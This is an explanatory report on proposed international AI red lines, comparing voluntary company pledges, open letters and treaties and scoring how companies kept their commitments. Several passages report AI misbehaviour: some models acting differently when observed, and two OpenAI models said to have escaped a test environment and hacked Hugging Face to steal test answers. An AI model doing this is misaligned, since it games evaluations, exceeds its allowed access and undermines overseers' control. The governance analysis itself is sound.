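# AI companies and international red lines: voluntary commitments versus binding treaties

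## What an AI red line is and what makes a limit binding

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that no developer or user may cross. Scientists and campaigners have proposed such limits for mass surveillance, nuclear launch decisions, help with building biological weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves. Several frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also published their own limits. Most of these are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires the companies to make or keep. A binding rule is an obligation under a statute or treaty, and breaking it has legal consequences.

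The idea of a red line comes largely from arms control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces it to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which all rest on the claim that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. In ordinary safety regulation, such as for cars or medicines, regulators accept some risk and try to keep it low. A red line allows none, so it must be worded precisely, because a vague absolute ban either blocks legitimate work or has no effect.

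### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A use red line prohibits people from using AI for a particular purpose. The standard example is mass surveillance. A system might be able to track faces across a city, but the red line would bar police forces and companies from using it for that.

A behaviour red line prohibits something that the system itself might do, even when a user asks for it. The usual example is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without authorisation. The same subject can be covered by red lines on both use and behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a household AI agent whose owner wants better security. Under a behaviour red line, the agent must refuse to track the neighbours' movements, and its developer must have built it so that clever prompting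 cannot overcome that refusal. This places the duty on the developer rather than the user. Enforcement also tends to come earlier, because governments mostly punish misuse after it happens but can impose design requirements before a system is switched on.

A capability red line limits what an AI system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a strong version in a draft treaty. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best humans in most or all domains. The treaty would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips and research into training methods that bring general-purpose systems significantly closer to superintelligence. Work on medical diagnosis or industrial automation would remain unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

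Campaigners often group AI capabilities with behaviours, but laws treat the two differently. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They argue that enforcement therefore begins only after harm occurs.

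### Why the nuclear line is easier to write

In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, sets three tests for a workable line: the prohibited conduct should be well-defined and measurable, a violation should be obviously unacceptable, and the line should hold across places and times. The nuclear line does well on all three. It covers a single act and concerns a handful of governments, and for any given launch procedure, the question of whether a person must give the order has a yes-or-no answer.

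"No uncontrollable AI" does well on the second and badly on the first. The nearest current equivalent is the "termination principle", a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down once they have lost meaningful control. But being uncontrollable is a property rather than an act. It depends on what would happen if somebody tried to stop the system, and a real attempt may come too late to be useful as a test. Testing in advance helps only if the system behaves the same way in the test as it will outside. Experts who met in London in December 2025 doubted that it would, since some models already act differently when they detect that someone is observing them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the record of that meeting, also notes that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any threshold on self-improvement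 is an arbitrary point on a continuum.

One option is to replace the vague line with a narrower one. The OECD.AI explainer notes that self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, while "power-seeking" does not. It is unclear, for example, whether a model seeks power when it gives a persuasive answer or requests more computing time to finish a task the user set. The explainer recommends defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The developer then has to prove that its system does not cross the line, though the explainer concedes that developers probably cannot do this for many current language models.

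One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that as a red line becomes more concrete, it moves further from the risk that motivated it. This seems right, since a model could stay on its original servers, never copy itself, and still be beyond anyone's effective control. Another participant, who used to work at a frontier developer, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

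Even the nuclear line is less clear than it first appears. An AI system could filter the radar data and draft the president's options and still satisfy the 2024 wording, because a human would give the final order. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader for that reason. In this resolution the Assembly voiced concern about distorted decision-making and shortened response times, and demanded human control over all nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, which had affirmed the narrower line a year earlier, voted against it, as did Russia, France and Britain. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

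The two governments have since gone further in words. According to the US treasury secretary, the two presidents agreed at a November 2026 meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Someone still has to turn the principle into procedures, and someone else has to check them.

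### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known request for international limits on AI, at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley ran the initiative. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

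The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make those lines operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the lines to build on and enforce existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI is held to shared thresholds. One natural reading is that governments would collect the limits that companies have already written for themselves, harmonise them and make them legally binding.

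Which limits those should be, the Call leaves to governments. The organisers say that the campaign endorses no specific line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. They do give examples. On the side of uses, they suggest prohibiting:

- the delegation of nuclear launch authority to AI
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
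- systems that pass themselves off as human
- the generation of child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors
- the manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts

Their examples of behaviours are the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or significant self-improvement without explicit human authorisation, and systems that nobody can terminate. Under the distinction drawn above, the first example is really a capability limit.

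Leaving the list open made the Call easier to sign but postponed the harder task of choosing specific red lines. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum had already found that some popular candidates fail their tests. Whether a system has given effective advice on a weapon, for instance, depends on the user's intent and what the user already knew.

The organisers are more definite about enforcement. They say any treaty should clearly list what it prohibits and include verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and that the parties should set up an independent body to oversee it. Yet by the deadline, the end of 2026, they hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Either would begin a treaty process but fall far short of operational red lines with robust enforcement.

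Governments have moved slowly in this direction. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. In November, a group of states accepted in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That timetable would run to late 2027, well past the Call's date.

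### From a promise to a law

The same sentence, such as "we will not release a model that can do X", can appear in a company policy or an act of parliament. Its force depends on whom it binds, who checks compliance, and what happens to someone who ignores it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, by its own word | The company, and any outsider it lets in | Criticism; the company may also rewrite the policy |
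| Joint pledge | Each company that signs, by its word | Journalists, campaigners, other signatories | Damage to reputation |
| Code of practice tied to a law | Companies that sign, while the law behind it binds all it covers | The regulator that enforces the law | Loss of an accepted way to show compliance; action under the law itself |
| Statute | Everyone within its legal reach | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders or other legal penalties |
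| Treaty | States that join | Other parties, or an international body if the treaty creates one | Pressure or countermeasures against the state |

A company policy can be very strict on paper. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards, and few statutes are as strict. But the policy has no second party, since OpenAI wrote the limit, decides whether a model has reached it and can amend the text.

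When companies make a pledge jointly, others witness it. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would count as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In September 2026 executives signed another accord after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) used the term "morally binding" for it, that is, not legally binding. Such pledges still have the advantage that they can reach further than any single legislature's laws. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) argues that red lines the robotics industry sets for itself may offer no firm legal basis for holding violators to account, but can apply worldwide, regardless of national jurisdiction.

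The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule. Developers choose whether to sign it, but the duties in the EU AI Act apply to them either way. The code sets out measures by which they can show that they meet those duties. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way, a burden it would not face for refusing a purely voluntary pledge. Participants at the London meeting suggested a different hybrid, in which companies would still set their own limits in published safety frameworks, but regulators would measure whether they follow them.

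A statute binds companies whether or not they consent. The EU AI Act bans a tier of "unacceptable" uses, including public social scoring and subliminal manipulation, and any company that sells into the Union must comply. But only 22 percent of the AI policy provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies they found has the power to act on its findings.

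### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind states, so a company such as OpenAI cannot ratify one, and an international body cannot ordinarily fine it. Draft AI treaties follow this pattern. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limiting the computing power used for advanced AI, and under it "State Parties" agree to build the means to detect and halt dangerous development. States would have to put that obligation into national law before it could bind a developer.

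Suppose governments agree to prohibit AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation. Each government ratifies the treaty, and its legislature then passes an act that defines replication, names a regulator and sets penalties. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers sketch a scheme in which this regulator would license advanced systems and carry out compulsory safety audits. A developer whose model broke the rule would face punishment under domestic law. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would develop common auditing methods and independently verify that systems from any country comply. If one country's regulator failed to enforce the rule, the other parties would raise the matter with that country's government.

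The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes that governments register large models and training runs domestically, and that access to global markets depend on whether a country's domestic rules meet the global standard. A developer would then have a commercial reason to want its own government to comply.

The chain can fail at the treaty itself, either because the treaty contains very little to enforce against a developer or because the states that matter stay out. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 as the first binding treaty on the subject, is "essentially technology-neutral" by the campaigners' own description. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows, as the organisers of the Call argue, that middle powers and civil society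 can produce binding law without the great military powers, but it binds only its parties. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the December 2026 conference at which the treaty's members called for human control over nuclear weapons in the age of AI.

Frontier AI is even more concentrated, with most leading models coming from the United States and China. Days after the Call's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A treaty that the United States did not join could still apply to what American developers offer in member countries, but not to what they train at home.

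## Who signed the calls for international limits

The Global Call was the third of five well-known public appeals about advanced AI since 2023. The appeals differ in how much they ask for, and the heads of the large AI companies have signed only some of them.

| Appeal | What it asked, and of whom | Signatories from AI companies | Companies themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | AI developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months | Elon Musk | None of the leading developers |
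| Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority; it names nobody to act | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | None; individuals signed |
| Global Call (September 2025) | Governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Ian Goodfellow (Google DeepMind) | Z.ai |
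| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold; it names nobody to act | No head of a leading developer | None of the leading developers |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | The US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development | Amodei, Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao (Meta), Anca Dragan (Google DeepMind) and over 1,300 other employees | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

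### From a warning to a demand

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It requires no specific action. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sceptics suspected a public relations motive, since a company gains if the public believes its product is powerful enough to end the world. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that the warning came from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies concerned.

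The day after the launch of the Global Call, which asked for binding rules, Jackson (2025) reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that the chief executives Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed it, although each had signed at least one of the 2023 appeals. The campaign's launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three senior AI company staff who did sign under "industry leaders and executives": Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind.

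The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has grown from about 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations to more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations. They now include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models, signed as a company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have not signed as organisations, and none appears to have commented publicly on the Call. Their silence is weak evidence of their views, since a company might oppose the idea, want to avoid annoying Washington, or not have been pressed for an answer. The organisers say that researchers from frontier companies attended their workshops and that chief executives have called for international oversight in general terms, but neither amounts to an endorsement.

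A month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It goes further than the Call by naming what should be banned. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The best-known signatories came from outside the frontier companies, such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026 a British MP and two members of the US Congress introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence.

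### Pacing the Frontier

The largest appeal from inside the industry appeared on 28 July 2026. It came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

*Pacing the Frontier* calls on the US government to support joint work between countries on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories say leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They argue that society may then need to buy time, but that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

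Pacing here means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it. The signatories ask for the means to do this, but their request does not require any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them when the time came, and did not want a pause.

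Published counts of the signatures vary because people kept adding their names. The first day's total was 1,134, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total reached 1,224 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 in early August.

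These numbers are small next to the companies' workforces. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a tally by the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
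| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn headcounts are imprecise and the list was still growing. They are also weak evidence about the people who did not sign, some of whom may not have seen the statement in time. Support was much stronger among senior leaders. Several Anthropic co-founders signed along with Amodei, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed along with Pachocki. Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI, also signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. xAI was conspicuously absent from the list.

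Altman is not among the leading signatories named in these accounts. He did, however, tell reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Critics called the wording too soft and too vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected to the opening, where the signatories say that a better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising the better commutes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, replied that a blunter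 text would have lost signatures.

The second complaint comes from IFP, a US policy institute, which noted that the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims and that "pacing" could describe many different policies. In IFP's own version of pacing, policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities could still improve much faster under this policy than they do today.

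Comments from the signatories suggest that they also had different policies in mind. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed the same sentence but was "not in favor of stopping". Both can sincerely support creating a way to slow or stop AI development, so the number of signatures measures how many people want that option, not how many would use it in a given situation.

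### Do chief executives avoid binding rules?

One explanation for the pattern of signatures is that company leaders sign warnings but avoid rules. This fits the Statement on AI Risk, which contains no rule, and the two appeals of 2025, which demand rules. It also fits *Pacing the Frontier*, though less obviously. Amodei asked a government to act, but he could do so without accepting a limit on any Anthropic model.

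Musk complicates the pattern. In 2023 he signed the pause letter, which made the most immediate demand of the five on AI developers. But he didn't launch his own developer, xAI, until later that year, so when he signed, the pause would have mainly affected other people's companies. By the time of the Global Call he was running a frontier developer, and he did not sign. Similarly, in a 2017 letter, Musk and other founders of AI and robotics companies urged the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons, which most of them did not make. Leaders may hold back because a rule would soon bind their own products, rather than because they dislike rules in general.

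There are at least two other explanations. One is that the appeals address different audiences. The Call was launched at the United Nations and asks for an international agreement, which the Trump administration opposes, while *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to join an effort it could help design. An American chief executive might find *Pacing the Frontier* much easier to sign, whatever he thinks of binding rules. The other is that the appeals came ten months apart. In that time, companies came to believe that automated research was close, and models began breaking out of test environments. Amodei has since proposed legislation in his own essays, which suggests that his position in 2025 is a poor guide to his position now.

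The staff signatures help a little in choosing between these explanations. Zaremba and Pachocki signed both the Call and *Pacing the Frontier*, so working at a frontier developer did not stop senior people from asking for binding limits in 2025. But people read a chief executive's signature as company policy. This favours the first explanation, or the one about Washington, over the idea that the industry had not yet noticed the risk. Five appeals and a handful of executives are too little evidence to settle the question. A clearer test would be whether a chief executive signs a demand for a specific, enforceable limit that his own company's next model might break.

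### What a signature commits an employer to

An employee who signs an open letter as an individual does not commit their employer to anything. The job title next to the name only identifies the signatory, and the company remains free to ignore the letter or lobby against it. Signatories to the Global Call indicate on the sign-up form whether they are an individual or an organisation. The organisers also warn that their published answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

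So Clinton's signature did not make Anthropic a supporter of the Call. Similarly, Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but thezvi records company endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A chief executive's signature is more informative to outsiders, because he can direct the company to act on it. It still creates no duty, and a successor could disown it. An endorsement by the company itself is the strongest of the three, because journalists and legislators can compare it with the company's later conduct. The two company endorsements of *Pacing the Frontier* differ in tone. Anthropic wrote that it supports the petition. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hopes to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". Neither company named a point at which it would slow down. Similarly, by signing the Call, Z.ai asked governments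 to set red lines but did not promise to observe any before they do.

The signatures are evidence of what insiders believe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously. Staff who build the systems know things that outsiders do not, and a company will find it harder to dismiss a concern as uninformed when its own chief scientist has put it in writing. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected signing to harm them.

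### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of 5 December 2026, governments had neither agreed on international red lines nor begun negotiating them. There was still time that year for the resolution or ministerial statement that the organisers hoped for, but not for the enforceable agreement that the Call demands.

The organisers had suggested several steps, starting with states endorsing a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Their later account of progress mentions a workshop in Delhi during the summit but no such endorsement. They also suggested that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July produce a document with clear and verifiable definitions. Delegations from 163 countries came, and Secretary-General Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, according to IISD. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally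 published* lists the summary's recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The next session is in May 2027.

In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later, the Finnish president's office published a statement in which leaders of more than twenty countries asked for human control of frontier AI. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, so the signatories did not include the countries that host most frontier developers.

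The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI that month. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the United States and China took opposite positions there. Kratsios, speaking for the White House as he had a year earlier, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The two countries did reach a narrow agreement on AI incidents, outside the UN process.

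Two of the Call's organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, responded on 24 September by joining a new appeal, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which recalls the original deadline and urges governments to open negotiations now. The statement gives priority to a red line on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. This was one of many possible red lines in the Call. The statement's signatories complain that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent bodies verify.

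In November ten companies and six countries signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French Center for AI Safety criticised as too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Later that month, participants at a summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

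Autonomous weapons, which are on the Call's list of examples, suggest how long it can take to get from appeal to negotiation. Company founders raised them with the UN in 2017. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres was still asking states on 24 November 2026 to begin negotiating a binding instrument on them.

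## Safety pledges signed jointly by AI companies, and whether they were kept

Governments have yet to negotiate binding red lines, but AI companies have made five notable joint pledges since 2023. These pledges give outsiders a standard for judging the companies' own conduct, whereas open letters usually ask somebody else to act. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking any of the five.

| Pledge | Companies | Notable absentees | Main promise | Who checks |
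|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 in the end, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | xAI | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report on them publicly | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 at first and 20 later, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Set risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | Each company, against its own framework |
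| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | Four layers of control over frontier models | An auditor that each company hires |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral | Google, Meta, xAI | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing | Outside testers, with no shared limits to test against |
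| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Contributors include Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon | Unclear | Ten broad principles | Nobody |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic took part in all five pledges. Microsoft did not sign the Accord but accepted outside testing in Paris six weeks later, and Google did the reverse. A company can therefore decline a pledge it dislikes and still cite another that it joined.

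### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration secured the first set of promises in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and public trust. On safety, they promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. On security, they promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. On public trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research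 risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight commitments is a red line. The general aim was that products should be safe before release, but the specific promise was to test them, and the text set no level of danger at which a company had to withhold a model.

The commitments also covered fewer models than the headlines suggested. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 was exempt. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model. This brought in companies behind the frontier but still left out any new model that was no better than its maker's previous best.

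The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The fullest test of whether companies kept these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). To turn loose wording into yes-or-no questions, the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a quotation from the original text. For example, the promise to guard model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

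The researchers then collected what each of the 16 companies had published up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company received one point on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

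The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. At least one company scored 100 percent on six of the eight commitments, so most of the promises could be kept and documented. On five of them, at least one company scored zero.

The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60 percent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, but all six forum members signed in the first round, so the data can hardly separate forum membership from early signing. Both patterns may reflect that these are large companies that build their own models and employ many people to write about them, rather than that joining or signing early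 makes a company more conscientious. Some of the other signatories largely do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues accept that a promise to secure model weights suits them poorly.

Companies scored by far the worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) averaged a little over 50 percent. Thin evidence is worrying here because somebody who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, so every other limit the developer has set depends on keeping the weights safe.

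### What a score based on disclosure cannot detect

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so an average of 53 percent does not mean that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have the best excuse for silence about how they protect their model weights, the area with the worst scores, because a detailed account could help a thief. A company may also have shared information about risks with a government or a rival and lack the authority to reveal it.

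The scores can also be too high, because a document can earn a point for a practice that exists mainly on paper. For example, a company that promises to empower its trust and safety teams can publish the team's remit, but readers cannot see whether executives listen to the team. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before its models began hacking outside systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, and that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. These events came well after the study's cut-off, so they do not show that OpenAI's top score was wrong, but reading published documents would not have revealed them.

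Yes-or-no scoring also doesn't measure how well a company kept a pledge. A company that gives outside testers an afternoon with a model can earn the same point as one that gives them three months.

It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything. Several signatories had red teams before they signed, and a company gets full credit even for something it would have done anyway. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that each signatory publish a report six months after a pledge, saying what it has done about each promise and whether its behaviour has changed. They also want each promise to specify what evidence would count as success and which companies or part of the industry it applies to. They consider the main design flaw of the 2023 pledges to be that the White House created no way to monitor them.

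### Why Seoul came closest to a red line

The Seoul commitments went further, because the signatories promised to hold some models back. The first sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. The commitments remain the broadest joint pledge, with signatories from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia.

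Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before training and before release. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it planned to stay below them and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

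This commitment has the form of a red line because the company must not proceed if a stated condition holds. It covers development as well as release, which matters because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

The weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. Companies are supposed to consider input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, but no outsider has to approve the result. Suppose one developer sets its threshold for biological weapons at giving real help to somebody with basic scientific training, and another sets it at enabling an expert to create a new kind of pathogen. The same model could be over the first threshold and well below the second. The first company would have to stop, while the second could release the model, and both would have kept their word. As with any company policy,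 the developer also judges its own compliance and can change the threshold later.

### How many companies kept the Seoul promises

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so 60 percent of the twenty signatories had published a framework ten months after the deadline. The number may have risen since, partly because the EU code of practice gives its signatories another reason to write one.

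Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu AI were among the companies missing from METR's list of those that had published their own limits. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had nevertheless signed the Global Call, which asks governments for binding limits on everyone.

The count has the same limits as the scoring of the 2023 commitments. It shows only that a document exists, so a framework with vague thresholds counts as much as one with precise thresholds. Still, on a generous reading, 60 percent is a decent result for a promise that nobody could enforce, and the twelve companies include most of the leading American developers.

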